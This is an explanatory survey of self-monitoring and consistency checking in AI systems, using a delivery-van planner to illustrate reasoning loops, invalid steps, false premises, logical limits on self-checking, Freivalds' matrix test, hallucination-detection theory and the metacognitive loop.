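# Self-monitoring and internal consistency checks in AI systems, and whether they can detect reasoning breakdown

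## What self-monitoring is and what counts as a reasoning breakdown

Self-monitoring in artificial intelligence means that a system observes its own reasoning while it works, usually so that it can stop, retry or ask for help when the reasoning goes wrong. Some programs look for contradictions among their own beliefs. Others compare what happened with what they predicted, or estimate how likely their answer is to be right. Researchers working on both the cognitive architectures of the 2000s (programs organised around a general theory of how a mind works) and the language models of 2026 have hoped that self-monitoring will make failures less frequent, or at least easier to notice. How well it works depends on the kind of failure. A system that contradicts itself leaves evidence in its own records, but those records contain no such evidence when it reasons correctly from a false starting point,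 such as a wrong address.

Suppose a program plans the morning round of one delivery van. It has a list of parcels with deadlines, a map with travel times and a record of each customer's location, and it works out in writing when to make each stop. One stop is a pharmacy that needs its parcel by noon.

### The object level and the meta level

Most of the vocabulary for self-monitoring comes from psychology. Proust's (2025) encyclopedia entry *Metacognition* traces that term to the child psychologist John Flavell, whose 1979 paper defined it as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena". Later writers adopted the structure that Nelson and Narens (1990) set out in *Metamemory*. It divides cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level and can change what it does. The meta level monitors the object level by receiving information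 from it, and controls it by starting, continuing or stopping its processes. Control gives the meta level no information about the object level, so monitoring has to be a separate component.

In the delivery agent, choosing the order of stops is object-level work. Counting the seconds since the plan last improved is monitoring, and deciding to stop planning and send the van out is control.

Nelson and Narens did not assume that monitoring is accurate. People's reports about their own memory can miss things that are there and add things that are not, and these errors matter because control relies on the reports. In one experiment they describe, people had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled only 49% of the items. The simplest reading is that control worked correctly, because people stopped studying when they judged that they had learned an item,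 but many of those judgments were wrong.

*Metareasoning* (Cox and Raja, 2008), a short manifesto for AI researchers, adds a level for doing beneath reasoning and metareasoning. For example, a van drives through town, a planner reasons about the route, and a metareasoner monitors and controls the planner. The classic metareasoning decision is whether to keep thinking. If the planner always has some plan ready, the metareasoner can weigh the expected gain from improving it against the delay. An agent can make that choice without ever looking for faults in its reasoning. Cox and Raja judged monitoring to be less studied than control. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) makes monitoring central by having the system record an explicit trace of its reasoning and then monitor that trace.

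None of these words has a settled meaning. Cox and Raja call the word "metareasoning" "overloaded" in *Metareasoning*, the book built around the manifesto. Usage in the language-model literature is even looser. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that "metacognition" there often means only that a model reflects on an output and revises it, which fits the psychologists' concept poorly. Other papers in the survey use the word for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, true or not, or for a change of strategy when a task's constraints change. A paper that reports metacognition in a language model may therefore have measured monitoring, control, both, or the quality of a revised output.

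### Three sources of alarm

A consistency check tests whether beliefs, steps or answers agree with one another. It needs no access to the world, but it will pass statements that are all wrong if they agree. The delivery agent can compare an arrival time in one line of its plan with a departure time in another, or plan the round five times and compare the results.

An expectation check compares events or performance with a prediction. By 1960, as Proust describes, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had analysed behaviour into units that test the current state against the desired one, act to reduce the difference, and test again until none is left. For the delivery agent, the prediction might be that the van reaches the pharmacy at 9:40. If the position signal puts it across the river at that time, something has gone wrong. A prediction can also concern the reasoning itself, such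 as that planning twelve stops should take under a minute. The metacognitive loop, a plug-in component for handling failures in AI systems, responds to violated expectations of this sort. The great advantage of expectation checks is that they can use evidence from outside the reasoning, though that evidence often arrives only after the van has left.

A confidence signal is the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right or to succeed. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) give the example of an engineer designing a bridge. Her "judgment of solvability" is high because she has experience with similar tasks, so she starts. Her "feeling of rightness" about her first design is only middling, so she looks for a better one. These signals affect what she does next, but they don't identify any particular fault in the design.

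Psychologists disagree about what confidence measures. They usually assume it tracks the chance of being correct, but Proust cites a line of experiments in which it instead tracked self-consistency, or how reliably the person would give the same answer again, right or wrong. Proust adds that when people reason in a hurry, the ease with which an answer comes creates an illusion that it is correct. If anything similar holds for machines, a confidence signal is partly a consistency check and can miss errors that the system makes consistently.

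### Language models, chains of thought and probes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought on hard problems. Since the chain is text, anyone can read and check it. Liu and colleagues list contradictions between the thinking and the answer among the known failures.

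A model produces its text from activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from these numbers. To build one for the delivery agent, researchers would collect activations from many plans, label each plan good or bad, and fit a weighted formula that separates good plans from bad ones. If the probe also works on new plans, the activations contain information about plan quality, but the model may not use it.

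In a system like this, the object level and the meta level are roles, and one network may fill both. When a reasoning model writes "wait, that can't be right", the same network that made the plan is checking it, with the same training. A false belief that caused an error in the plan may well cause the check to miss it. Errors that a reasoner and its checker share in this way are common-cause errors.

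### Five kinds of breakdown

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define a reasoning failure as a response that diverges significantly from expected "logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". A monitor has to judge the reasoning process, often before there is any response, so for monitoring, a reasoning breakdown is better defined as a state in which a system's reasoning no longer supports its conclusions or no longer progresses towards its goal. A system in this state can still give a correct answer. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies models stored at reduced numerical precision, classifies such cases as "hollow convergence", where the answer is correct but the reasoning is incomplete, skipped or impossible to verify.

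The most obvious kind of reasoning breakdown is an explicit contradiction. For example, line 3 of a delivery plan might have the van at the pharmacy at 9:40, while line 17 has it leaving the depot for the first time at 10:00. A consistency check that compares these two lines will catch the contradiction, but the hard part is finding which lines to compare. A plan of 40 statements has 780 pairs, and some contradictions involve three statements. A plan could put the pharmacy before the school, the school before the bakery, and the bakery before the pharmacy. Any two of these statements are consistent, so checking pairs would miss the contradiction.

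A loop or stall may contain no contradiction. For example, the agent might swap the pharmacy and the school, find the plan slightly worse, swap them back and start again. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appears at least 20 times. When tokens were chosen without randomness, a small model called OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to competition mathematics problems, compared with 4% for the larger model whose outputs it was trained on.

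Repeated text is a late sign of a reasoning loop. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, grouped one model's sentences by their activations and found the model cycling through the same groups while the wording still varied. Once the verbatim loop begins, the entropy of the next-token probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) falls towards zero. Pipis and colleagues likewise found that a model's confidence in continuing a repetition grows as it repeats. A monitor that treats high token probabilities as a sign of sound reasoning would therefore rate the loop as the soundest part of the chain. Duan and colleagues also saw a surge of reflective phrases, opening with "But" or "Wait", just before many loops, so text that reads like self-monitoring can be an early symptom of breakdown.

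A plausible but invalid step leaves much less evidence of the error. The agent writes that if the ring road is jammed, the pharmacy parcel will be late. It then writes that the parcel is going to be late, concludes that the ring road is jammed, and sends the van through the town centre. The conclusion does not follow, because the parcel could be late for other reasons, such as a late start, yet no two lines conflict and nothing repeats. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsafe reasoning into nine types and describes this one as a step that is unjustified "despite its surface plausibility". A check can find the missing link between the step and the lines before it only by redoing the inference. Low confidence at that step might help, unless the fluency of the sentence raises the confidence.

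Reasoning can also break down when every step is valid but one premise is false. If the customer record gives the pharmacy's old address, the travel times can be right for that address and the plan can meet every deadline, but the van will still go to an empty shop. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* calls it "premise hijacking" when a model accepts a false assumption and reasons correctly from it. This counts as a breakdown because a false premise can't support the conclusion, even if every step between them is valid.

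How easily a system can detect corrupted information depends on where the corruption entered. Wang and colleagues describe models that misread a question, or silently drop one of its conditions, and then reason coherently from the misreading. A check against the original question can find that mismatch. If the customer record itself is wrong and the system has no second source, it has nothing to check the record against. Five new plans will all send the van to the same empty shop, probably with high confidence, and the driver will have to report the problem. This is a consistent error, meaning a wrong conclusion that contradicts nothing else the system holds.

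The monitor can break too. If the routine that compares arrival times with deadlines reads the pharmacy's noon deadline as midnight, it will pass every late plan, and engineers will see no warnings, just as they would if the monitor were working and the plans were sound. The opposite fault, flagging sound plans, is easier to notice. One response is to add more monitors, as in Catriona Kennedy's design, included in the book by Cox and Raja, where several meta levels monitor and protect one another. This helps to the extent that the monitors fail independently, but two monitors that read deadlines from the same faulty table will make the same mistakes. Engineers can test a monitor more directly through fault seeding, in which they plant known errors in the plans and count how many it catches.

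### Detecting, locating, diagnosing, repairing

Detecting a failure means establishing that something is wrong, locating it means finding the faulty step, diagnosing it means finding the cause, and repairing it means changing the plan or the planner. Suppose an agent's plan sends a driver to a pharmacy's old address. When the driver phones from the empty shop, the agent detects the failure. The faulty step is the line with the address, and the cause is that nobody updated the record when the pharmacy moved. The repair is to update the record, because changing only today's route would leave tomorrow's plan wrong.

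A system can detect that its reasoning has gone wrong and still fail to correct it. Pipis and colleagues describe a model working on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It misapplied the condition for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started over, then repeated this cycle several more times. The model detected the contradiction each time but never found the step that produced it, so restarting led back to the same mistake.

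Benchmark designers therefore score these abilities separately. PRMBench, which *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses to test models as step-by-step verifiers, has one score for judging steps correctly and another for identifying the first wrong one. Diagnosis is also easier for a researcher than for a monitor checking a system as it runs. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, a language model sorted wrong answers into types of failure with access to the correct answer, which the delivery agent doesn't have.

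An older program, Meta-AQUA, extended the sequence to include learning. As Cox and Raja describe it, the program tried to explain unusual events in stories and kept a trace of its decisions. When an explanation failed, it examined the trace, worked out why, and set learning goals to improve its later understanding. This process depends on an explicit record of the reasoning, which Meta-AQUA's designers built in. A language model's closest equivalent is its chain of thought, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that this records what the network computed.

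### Hit rate, false-alarm rate, AUROC and calibration

Suppose the agent makes 100 plans, 20 of them bad, and a monitor flags 15 of the bad plans and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Its hit rate is 15/20, or 75%, and its false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common bad plans are. Here, 15 of the 23 alarms are real. If the same monitor checks 1,000 plans, 20 of them bad, it will raise about 98 false alarms and 15 real ones, so roughly seven in eight alarms will be false.

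Many monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes how well the score separates failures from successes across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. For example, a monitor might give two bad plans scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound plans scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad plan has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one sound plan, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

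Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent assigns 90% confidence to each of 50 plans, about 45 should work; if only 30 do, it is overconfident. A well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell which of its plans are bad. An agent that assigns 80% confidence to every plan and succeeds with 80 in 100 is perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for good and bad plans. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction between metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. Psychologists also have finer measures, meta-d′ and M-ratio, that account for skill at the task itself.

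A high AUROC applies only to the kind of failure it was measured on. Duan and colleagues trained probes to distinguish activations inside a loop from activations during normal reasoning, and on two models the probes scored between 0.996 and 1.000. A program could also catch these loops by counting repeated phrases. Invalid steps and false premises are much harder to spot in the text, and the scores give little reason to expect similar results for them.

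## What theory proves about systems that check themselves

Three or more statements can conflict even when every pair is consistent, so a complete consistency check has to test whether the statements could all be true together. Logicians know a good deal about how hard this test is.

### How hard it is to check consistency

The simplest setting is propositional logic, which uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine basic statements that are each true or false, such as "the van visits the pharmacy before the school". With 40 basic statements there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to assign true and false. A set of statements is consistent if at least one assignment makes all of them true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. It is NP-complete, which means that a program can verify a proposed assignment quickly, and that a fast method for SAT would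 yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to verify. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all inputs, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. SAT solvers still settle many very large problems in practice, because those problems have structure that the worst cases lack. A self-monitor working with statements of this kind can always check consistency completely in principle, but it may run out of time before the check finishes.

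First-order logic adds statements about all or some members of a domain, which may be infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that Alonzo Church proved first-order logic undecidable in 1936. No mechanical procedure, even with unlimited time, can determine for every sentence whether it is a theorem of logic. This rules out a general consistency checker, because a conclusion B follows from a premise A exactly when A and "not B" are inconsistent, so a procedure that could always test consistency could also test every inference.

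A program can still detect any inconsistency in a set of first-order sentences, though it cannot always confirm that a set is consistent. The main theorem of Kurt Gödel's 1929 dissertation was the completeness theorem for first-order logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. It guarantees that if a set of first-order sentences cannot all be true together, a contradiction can be derived from them in finitely many steps. A program that goes through all possible derivations in order of length will therefore eventually find any contradiction. If there is none, the search never ends, and a million steps without a contradiction do not rule out finding one later. Adding a second search, for proofs of consistency, does not solve this problem in general. If some procedure could list all the consistent sets, running it alongside the first search would decide whether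 any given set is consistent, which Church's theorem rules out.

In propositional logic the asymmetry is reversed. A single satisfying assignment is a short proof of consistency, but no known proof system always gives a short proof of inconsistency.

Many useful checks avoid undecidability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several theories that a program can decide completely, including Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. A delivery schedule that uses only whole minutes, sums and comparisons falls under the second of these. An engineer can therefore get a complete consistency check by restricting what the system can express, but the restricted language will leave out some beliefs, perhaps important ones.

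### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel proved, in his second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent formal system F containing a modest amount of arithmetic does not prove Cons(F), a sentence of arithmetic that encodes "there is no proof in F that 0 = 1". A formal system is a set of axioms and inference rules for which a program can recognise every axiom and every correct proof. Arithmetic matters because numbers can serve as codes for sentences and proofs, so a theory about numbers can include statements about its own proofs. The theorem is much narrower than the claim, often attributed to Gödel, that a system can't check itself.

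The proof relies on the first incompleteness theorem, which gives a sentence G that F cannot prove if F is consistent. The reasoning behind that theorem is elementary enough to carry out inside F, so F proves "if Cons(F), then G". If F also proved Cons(F), it would prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent.

The encoding of "provable" has to meet certain conditions. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised an artificial definition that accepts a proof of a statement only if no proof with a smaller code number refutes that statement. F can prove its own consistency when consistency is expressed in Rosser's terms, but this is no evidence that F is consistent, because the definition builds in what needed proving. Designers of self-checks can also build the result they want into the definition of the check, in ways that are harder to notice.

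The theorem doesn't stop a system from finding its own errors. If F is inconsistent, some finite derivation ends in 0 = 1, and a program searching F's proofs will find it. A typical monitor only has to compare particular statements, such as lines 3 and 17 of a plan, which is a far more modest task than proving Cons(F), a claim about every possible proof. The theorem also doesn't make F's consistency unknowable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theories can be conclusively shown to be consistent, but only by methods that go beyond the theory itself.

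A system's proof of its own consistency would also be of doubtful value, because in classical logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent. A proof of Cons(F) inside F would therefore be no evidence that F is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem it would show that F is inconsistent. Active logic, a formalism for reasoners that must keep working after a contradiction, prevents a contradiction from proving every statement. Language models have no fixed list of axioms and regularly contradict themselves, so Gödel's theorem doesn't directly apply to their outputs.

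### Loops and time limits

A related limit applies to monitors that look for loops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program and use H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D would then run forever if H answered "stops", and stop if H answered "runs forever". Given its own text, D would do the opposite of what H answered, so H would be wrong about D.

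A monitor can still prove that some programs are stuck in a loop by comparing their internal states. If a deterministic program returns to exactly the same state, including everything in its memory, it will repeat itself forever. But this test can easily miss a loop. An agent that keeps swapping the pharmacy and the school is stuck, but if it adds a line to a log at each swap, no two of its states are identical.

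Engineers therefore use time limits, which can't distinguish a stuck process from a slow one. Suppose the delivery planner tries every order of twelve stops. There are 479,001,600 orders, the search takes 50 seconds, and the engineers set a limit of two minutes. Then a customer adds a thirteenth stop. There are now 13 times as many orders and the search needs almost eleven minutes, so the monitor will stop it every time, even though it is working correctly. Raising the limit to fifteen minutes lets this search finish, but a stuck planner then wastes fifteen minutes before anyone intervenes. Any fixed limit will stop some computations that would have finished. Counting repeated phrases, as Pipis and colleagues did for language models, also sets a limit, and it could misfire on a long table with many identical rows.

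### A consistent set of beliefs can be false

Even a perfect consistency check would miss false beliefs that are consistent with the agent's other beliefs. Suppose an agent believes P ("the pharmacy is in Mill Street"), Q ("the parcel will reach the pharmacy by noon") and "if P, then Q". All three beliefs are true when P and Q are both true, so they are consistent, and a SAT solver would return that assignment as the proof. But if the pharmacy has moved and the van is taking the parcel to an empty shop, P and Q are both false. The solver has shown only that the three beliefs can be true together, because it has no information about the pharmacy or the van.

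Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent F can't prove Cons(F), so adding the negation of Cons(F) as an axiom creates no contradiction. The enlarged system is consistent even though one of its axioms falsely states that F is inconsistent. Because it contains F, it also proves that it is itself inconsistent, so anyone who trusted its theorems about itself would look for a fault that doesn't exist.

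Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth rules out the most ambitious kind of general truth test a system could have for its own sentences. If a system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it has no formula Tr for which it proves "Tr(A) if and only if A" for every sentence A. With such a formula, one could construct a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", and a contradiction would follow. A separate, richer language can define truth for the original one, but the same problem then arises for the richer language. The theorem has limited practical importance, because the agent can find out where the pharmacy is by making a phone call, without a universal definition of truth.

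### Programs that check their work

Checking a single answer to a well-defined question can be much easier than checking a whole system of beliefs. Someone who has solved an equation for x can check the solution by substituting it into the original equation. This usually takes less work than solving the equation, and it does not repeat the steps where the mistake might be. Running the same program twice on the same input is a poor check, since it may reveal a temporary hardware fault but will reproduce any error in the code.

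*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) turned this idea into a theory. *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* (Mori and Itoh, 1994) restates the definition of a checker. Suppose a program P is supposed to compute a function f. A checker for f is a fast randomised program that takes an input x and may call P on any inputs. If P is right on all inputs, the checker must output "correct" with probability at least 2/3 for every x. If P is wrong on x, the checker must output "incorrect" with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the check and taking the majority answer pushes both probabilities towards 1.

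The definition allows the checker to give either answer when P is right on x but wrong on some other input. An answer of "incorrect" therefore means that P has a fault, though possibly not on x, and "correct" is evidence only that P's output on x is right.

The best-known example, a test for matrix products that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, is older than the general theory. A matrix is a table of numbers, in this case with n rows and n columns. Multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion for n = 1,000. Suppose a program returns C as the product of A and B. Freivalds' test uses coin flips to make a list r of n zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If AB = C, the two must be equal. The test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes at most 3n² multiplications, or three million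 for n = 1,000. There are faster ways to multiply matrices than the schoolbook method, but they are still slower than the test.

Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose the program returns a C with rows (4, 6) and (10, 13), so that one entry is wrong. There are four possible lists r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
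|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | fail |

Half of the lists expose the error, and the share is never lower for wrong products of any size. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The test passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i. Fix all the coin flips except the jth, and let s be their contribution to entry i. That entry is s if the jth flip gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. Since d is not zero, at most one of these values is zero, so the jth flip has at least an even chance of exposing the error.

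A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/2^20, or about one in a million. For n = 1,000, the 20 rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for redoing the product. A correct product always passes, so the false-alarm rate is zero, and the hit rate after 20 rounds is above 99.9999%. Achieving these rates requires no knowledge of how the program works or why it failed.

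### What the test needs and everyday reasoning lacks

Among other conditions, this requires a task that takes less computation to check than to do. Parts of the delivery problem qualify. Adding up a dozen travel times shows whether a plan meets its deadlines, while finding such a plan may mean searching through hundreds of millions of possible orderings. Nobody knows a similarly quick way to verify that a plan is the shortest possible. Calculation also can't show whether the pharmacy has moved. Similarly, Freivalds' test checks whether C is the product of the A and B it receives, so it can't detect that someone typed A incorrectly.

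The random choices also have to be independent of the error. If the program knew in advance that r would be (1, 0), it could fill the second column of C with any numbers and still pass. Generating new random bits for every check is the simplest safeguard, but not always the only one. *Software reliability via run time result checking* (Wasserman and Blum, 1997) presents a checker that uses stored randomness for operations such as the Fourier transform. Mori and Itoh also assume that P is static, meaning that its output depends only on the current input, not on earlier questions. A language model in a long conversation breaks this assumption because it also processes the earlier questions and answers.

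Finally, a check is useful only if the checker can be trusted. Freivalds' test checks a matrix product with a few lines of code that share nothing with the routine that computed it. A language model that reviews its own plan lacks this separation, so twenty reviews are not twenty independent rounds of checking.

Mori and Itoh cite proofs that, under an assumption from complexity theory, some functions have no checker. Their own paper proves that, if one-way permutations exist, some problems have a checker, which detects a program's errors, but no self-corrector, which would repair them. A self-corrector uses a program with a low error rate to compute the right answer on every input. One-way permutations are functions that shuffle the strings of each length and are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

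The problem takes three strings of length n, called y, p and z. The answer is "yes" only if z is all zeros and the number of positions where p and x both have a 1 is odd, where x is the string for which g(x) = y. Checking is possible because the checker can recover x one bit at a time by asking a program that solves the problem about strings p that contain a single 1. The checker can then confirm that g(x) = y and work out the right answer itself. Correction fails because a self-corrector would have to work even on a trivial program that answers "yes" whenever z is all zeros and "no" otherwise. That program is wrong on fewer than one in 2^n inputs, but all its errors occur when z is all zeros, which is the only case where the problem is difficult. Correcting those errors would give a fast way to reverse g.

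### Learning to detect hallucinations from examples

The equation AB = C fully defines a right answer, but general factual claims have no such equation, so a detector has to learn from examples what is true. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines when this can work, and counts anything outside the set of true statements as a hallucination.

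Karbasi and colleagues model a world as the set of statements that are true in it. The detector has a numbered list of possible worlds, which may be infinite, and can look up whether any statement is true in any of them, but it doesn't know which world is the real one. It receives true statements one at a time, in an order chosen by an opponent who may repeat statements but must eventually present every true one. It can also check whether the language model may output a given statement. After each true statement it receives, the detector gives a verdict on whether the language model hallucinates at all. It succeeds if all its verdicts are right from some point on, even if nobody can tell when that point has arrived. There are no prompts, no errors in the statements it receives and no limits on computing time. These assumptions mostly favour the detector, and the researchers chose them so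 that a negative result would reflect the task itself instead of current technology.

A small example shows why true statements alone may not be enough to detect hallucination. Let statement n be "the beacon flashes at least n times". In world n the beacon flashes exactly n times, so only statements 1 to n are true. The list of possible worlds contains world n for every n, plus one world in which the beacon flashes forever. The language model outputs every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where the beacon flashes forever. The opponent first repeats statement 1. The detector would receive the same input in world 1, so it must eventually give the verdict "hallucinates". The opponent then repeats statement 2 until the detector gives that verdict again, moves on to statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so the real world is the one where the beacon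 flashes forever, which means the model was right and the detector gave the wrong verdict infinitely many times.

The general theorem is that hallucinations can be detected for a given list of possible worlds exactly when a learner, given the same examples, could identify the real world from that list. If such a learner exists, the detector waits until it has settled on the real world, then searches for a statement that the model outputs but that is false in that world. The proof in the other direction builds a learner from a detector. True examples eliminate every world in which they are false, but they cannot eliminate a world that contains all the real truths and some extra statements. To eliminate those worlds, the learner treats each candidate world as a language model's output and runs the detector on it, which flags any world with extra statements as hallucinating.

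In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out when identification is possible. Every world on the list needs a finite set of its own truths that does not fit inside any smaller world on the list. The endless beacon has no such set, because any finite number of flashes also fits a world in which the beacon later stops. Few lists meet this condition, so Karbasi and colleagues describe detection from correct examples as typically impossible. They illustrate this with a list in which world i consists of the multiples of i, and they state that no detector exists for it. But this list meets the condition. A learner that always guesses the smallest number seen so far will settle on the right world, so a detector does exist by their theorem, which the mistake in the example does not affect.

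Labelled errors reverse the result. In the second version of the game, the opponent presents every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector checks whether the model outputs any statement labelled false. If the beacon stops after five flashes, statement 6 eventually arrives with the label "false", and the detector catches the model. This method works for every countable list of worlds.

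Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is weaker than it sounds because the theorem assumes that every false statement eventually receives a label, so the detector never has to generalise, whereas human raters label only a tiny sample. The paper leaves open how many labels are enough and whether the method still works when some labels are wrong. The negative theorem is also less discouraging than its title suggests. It concerns whether a model ever outputs anything false, and nobody doubts that today's language models do. Users want to know whether the answer in front of them is wrong, and a detector that catches 90% of wrong answers would be valuable even though it fails the theorem's standard. The theorem also does not cover detectors with other sources of evidence, such as a database or a measuring instrument.

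### When flagging errors improves a system

Detecting an error is useful only if it can lead to a better outcome. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) warns that even a very accurate error signal may not improve a system. For the proof, it cites *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025), which studies rules that flag a classifier's outputs and considers the simplest response to a flag, withholding the output.

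Let p be the precision of the system, meaning the share of its outputs that are right. Let q be the share of outputs that the monitor flags, and e the error rate among the flagged ones. Withholding them changes the precision by

q/(1 − q) × (e − (1 − p)).

The first factor is positive, so precision rises exactly when e is greater than 1 − p, meaning that flagged outputs are wrong more often than outputs in general. The formula follows from counting cases and does not assume that errors are independent. For the delivery agent whose monitor flagged 15 of 20 bad plans and 8 of 80 sound ones, p is 0.8, q is 0.23 and e is 15/23, or about 0.65. Precision rises by about 0.135, and 72 of the 77 remaining plans are sound. However, customers lose the 8 sound plans that the monitor flagged. Withholding outputs can lower recall, the share of right answers that the system delivers, but cannot raise it.

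Withholding flagged outputs raises precision if they are wrong more often than outputs in general. A monitor can therefore help even when most of its alarms are false, as long as the system's general error rate is low enough. This benefit can disappear when circumstances change. If 30% of flagged plans and 20% of all plans are wrong, withholding the flagged ones raises precision. If a road closure then raises the general error rate to 35% while the rate among flagged plans stays at 30%, withholding them lowers precision.

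Replacing a flagged answer is harder than withholding it. Suppose a vision system flags some of the cars it has labelled "Toyota", and of these cars 40% are Toyotas, 30% are Dodges and 30% are Fords. The flag is informative because 60% of the labels are wrong, but changing them all to any other single label would make at least 70% wrong. Shakarian and colleagues prove a related result: if the flagged cars are Dodges no more often than the cars already labelled "Dodge" are, relabelling them as Dodges can't raise the precision of that label. This result concerns only one label. If 20% of the flagged cars were Toyotas and 50% were Dodges, relabelling them as Dodges would make the system right more often overall, even if it lowered the precision of "Dodge".

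The limit disappears if the flag triggers new work. Shakarian describes a system that turns mathematical text into equations and sends flagged outputs to a stronger language model. Only 48.8% of the flags pointed to real errors, yet the final accuracy was 87.7%. Shakarian does not report the accuracy without the flags, so we can't tell from these figures how much the monitor contributed.

### From proofs to physical machines

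These theorems apply to a computer only to the extent that it behaves like the mathematical object in the proof. The proof for Freivalds' test assumes exact arithmetic, but computers usually multiply large matrices with rounded numbers. A(Br) and Cr can then differ slightly even when the program is sound, so engineers have to ignore differences below some threshold. A strict threshold produces false alarms and a loose one misses small errors, so neither the zero false-alarm rate nor the bound of 1/2 carries over automatically. The coin flips are also not truly random, because they usually come from a generator that computes them from a starting number. And a memory fault can damage C just after it passes the test.

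The impossibility results also depend on idealisation. Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat a state, so its loops are decidable in principle. But even 1,000 bits of memory allow about 10^301 states, far too many to wait for a repetition. In practice, the machine behaves as the theorem would suggest, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

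Impossibility proofs don't show how often a checker will fail in practice. Church's theorem rules out a checker that can correctly decide whether every set of first-order sentences is consistent, but it doesn't rule out one that can do so for every set a delivery company will ever write. Proofs that a checker works depend on the accuracy of its data. An engineer can prove that a routine flags every plan that misses a deadline in its table, and the proof will remain valid even if someone enters a pharmacy's noon deadline as midnight. Engineers have to run the system to learn how often such errors occur, and introduce them deliberately to learn whether another part of the system would detect them.

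## Cognitive architectures tested with deliberate disturbances

In the 2000s, several research groups built monitors into AI programs and disturbed the programs on purpose by changing a simulated world or corrupting part of the code. Much of this work was a response to brittleness, the tendency of otherwise capable programs to fail completely when conditions differ slightly from those their designers planned for. Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, give two examples. A driverless car in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a robot race, kept trying to drive through a fence it could not detect. A satellite received a command to turn away from Earth towards an object but no command to turn back, and once it had turned, nobody could send it one.

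Both failures violated very general expectations. A car that is driving should move forward, and a satellite should hear from Earth often. Checking for forward movement would also catch problems caused by mud, a locked wheel or a flat battery, without the designers having to list them in advance. Anderson and Perlis designed the metacognitive loop around such expectations. It is a monitor that attaches to another program, the host.

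### Note, assess, guide

The loop has three steps. First, the monitor notes an anomaly, which is any departure from what the host expected. Second, it assesses the anomaly by comparing it with a stored list of anomaly types, each with a list of possible responses. Third, it picks a response, guides how it is carried out and keeps checking whether it works. If nothing on the list matches, the monitor asks for help, uses trial and error, postpones the task, gives up or ignores the problem.

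ALFRED, a dialogue program that passes a user's typed orders to a simulated railway, shows how the steps work. When a user typed "Send the Metro to Boston", an earlier program replied only that it could not process the request. ALFRED notes that "Metro" is an unknown word and asks what it means. Once the user explains that it is another name for the Metroliner, ALFRED sends the train. If the user stops replying, ALFRED repeats its question, then asks whether everything is all right, and finally stops expecting an answer.

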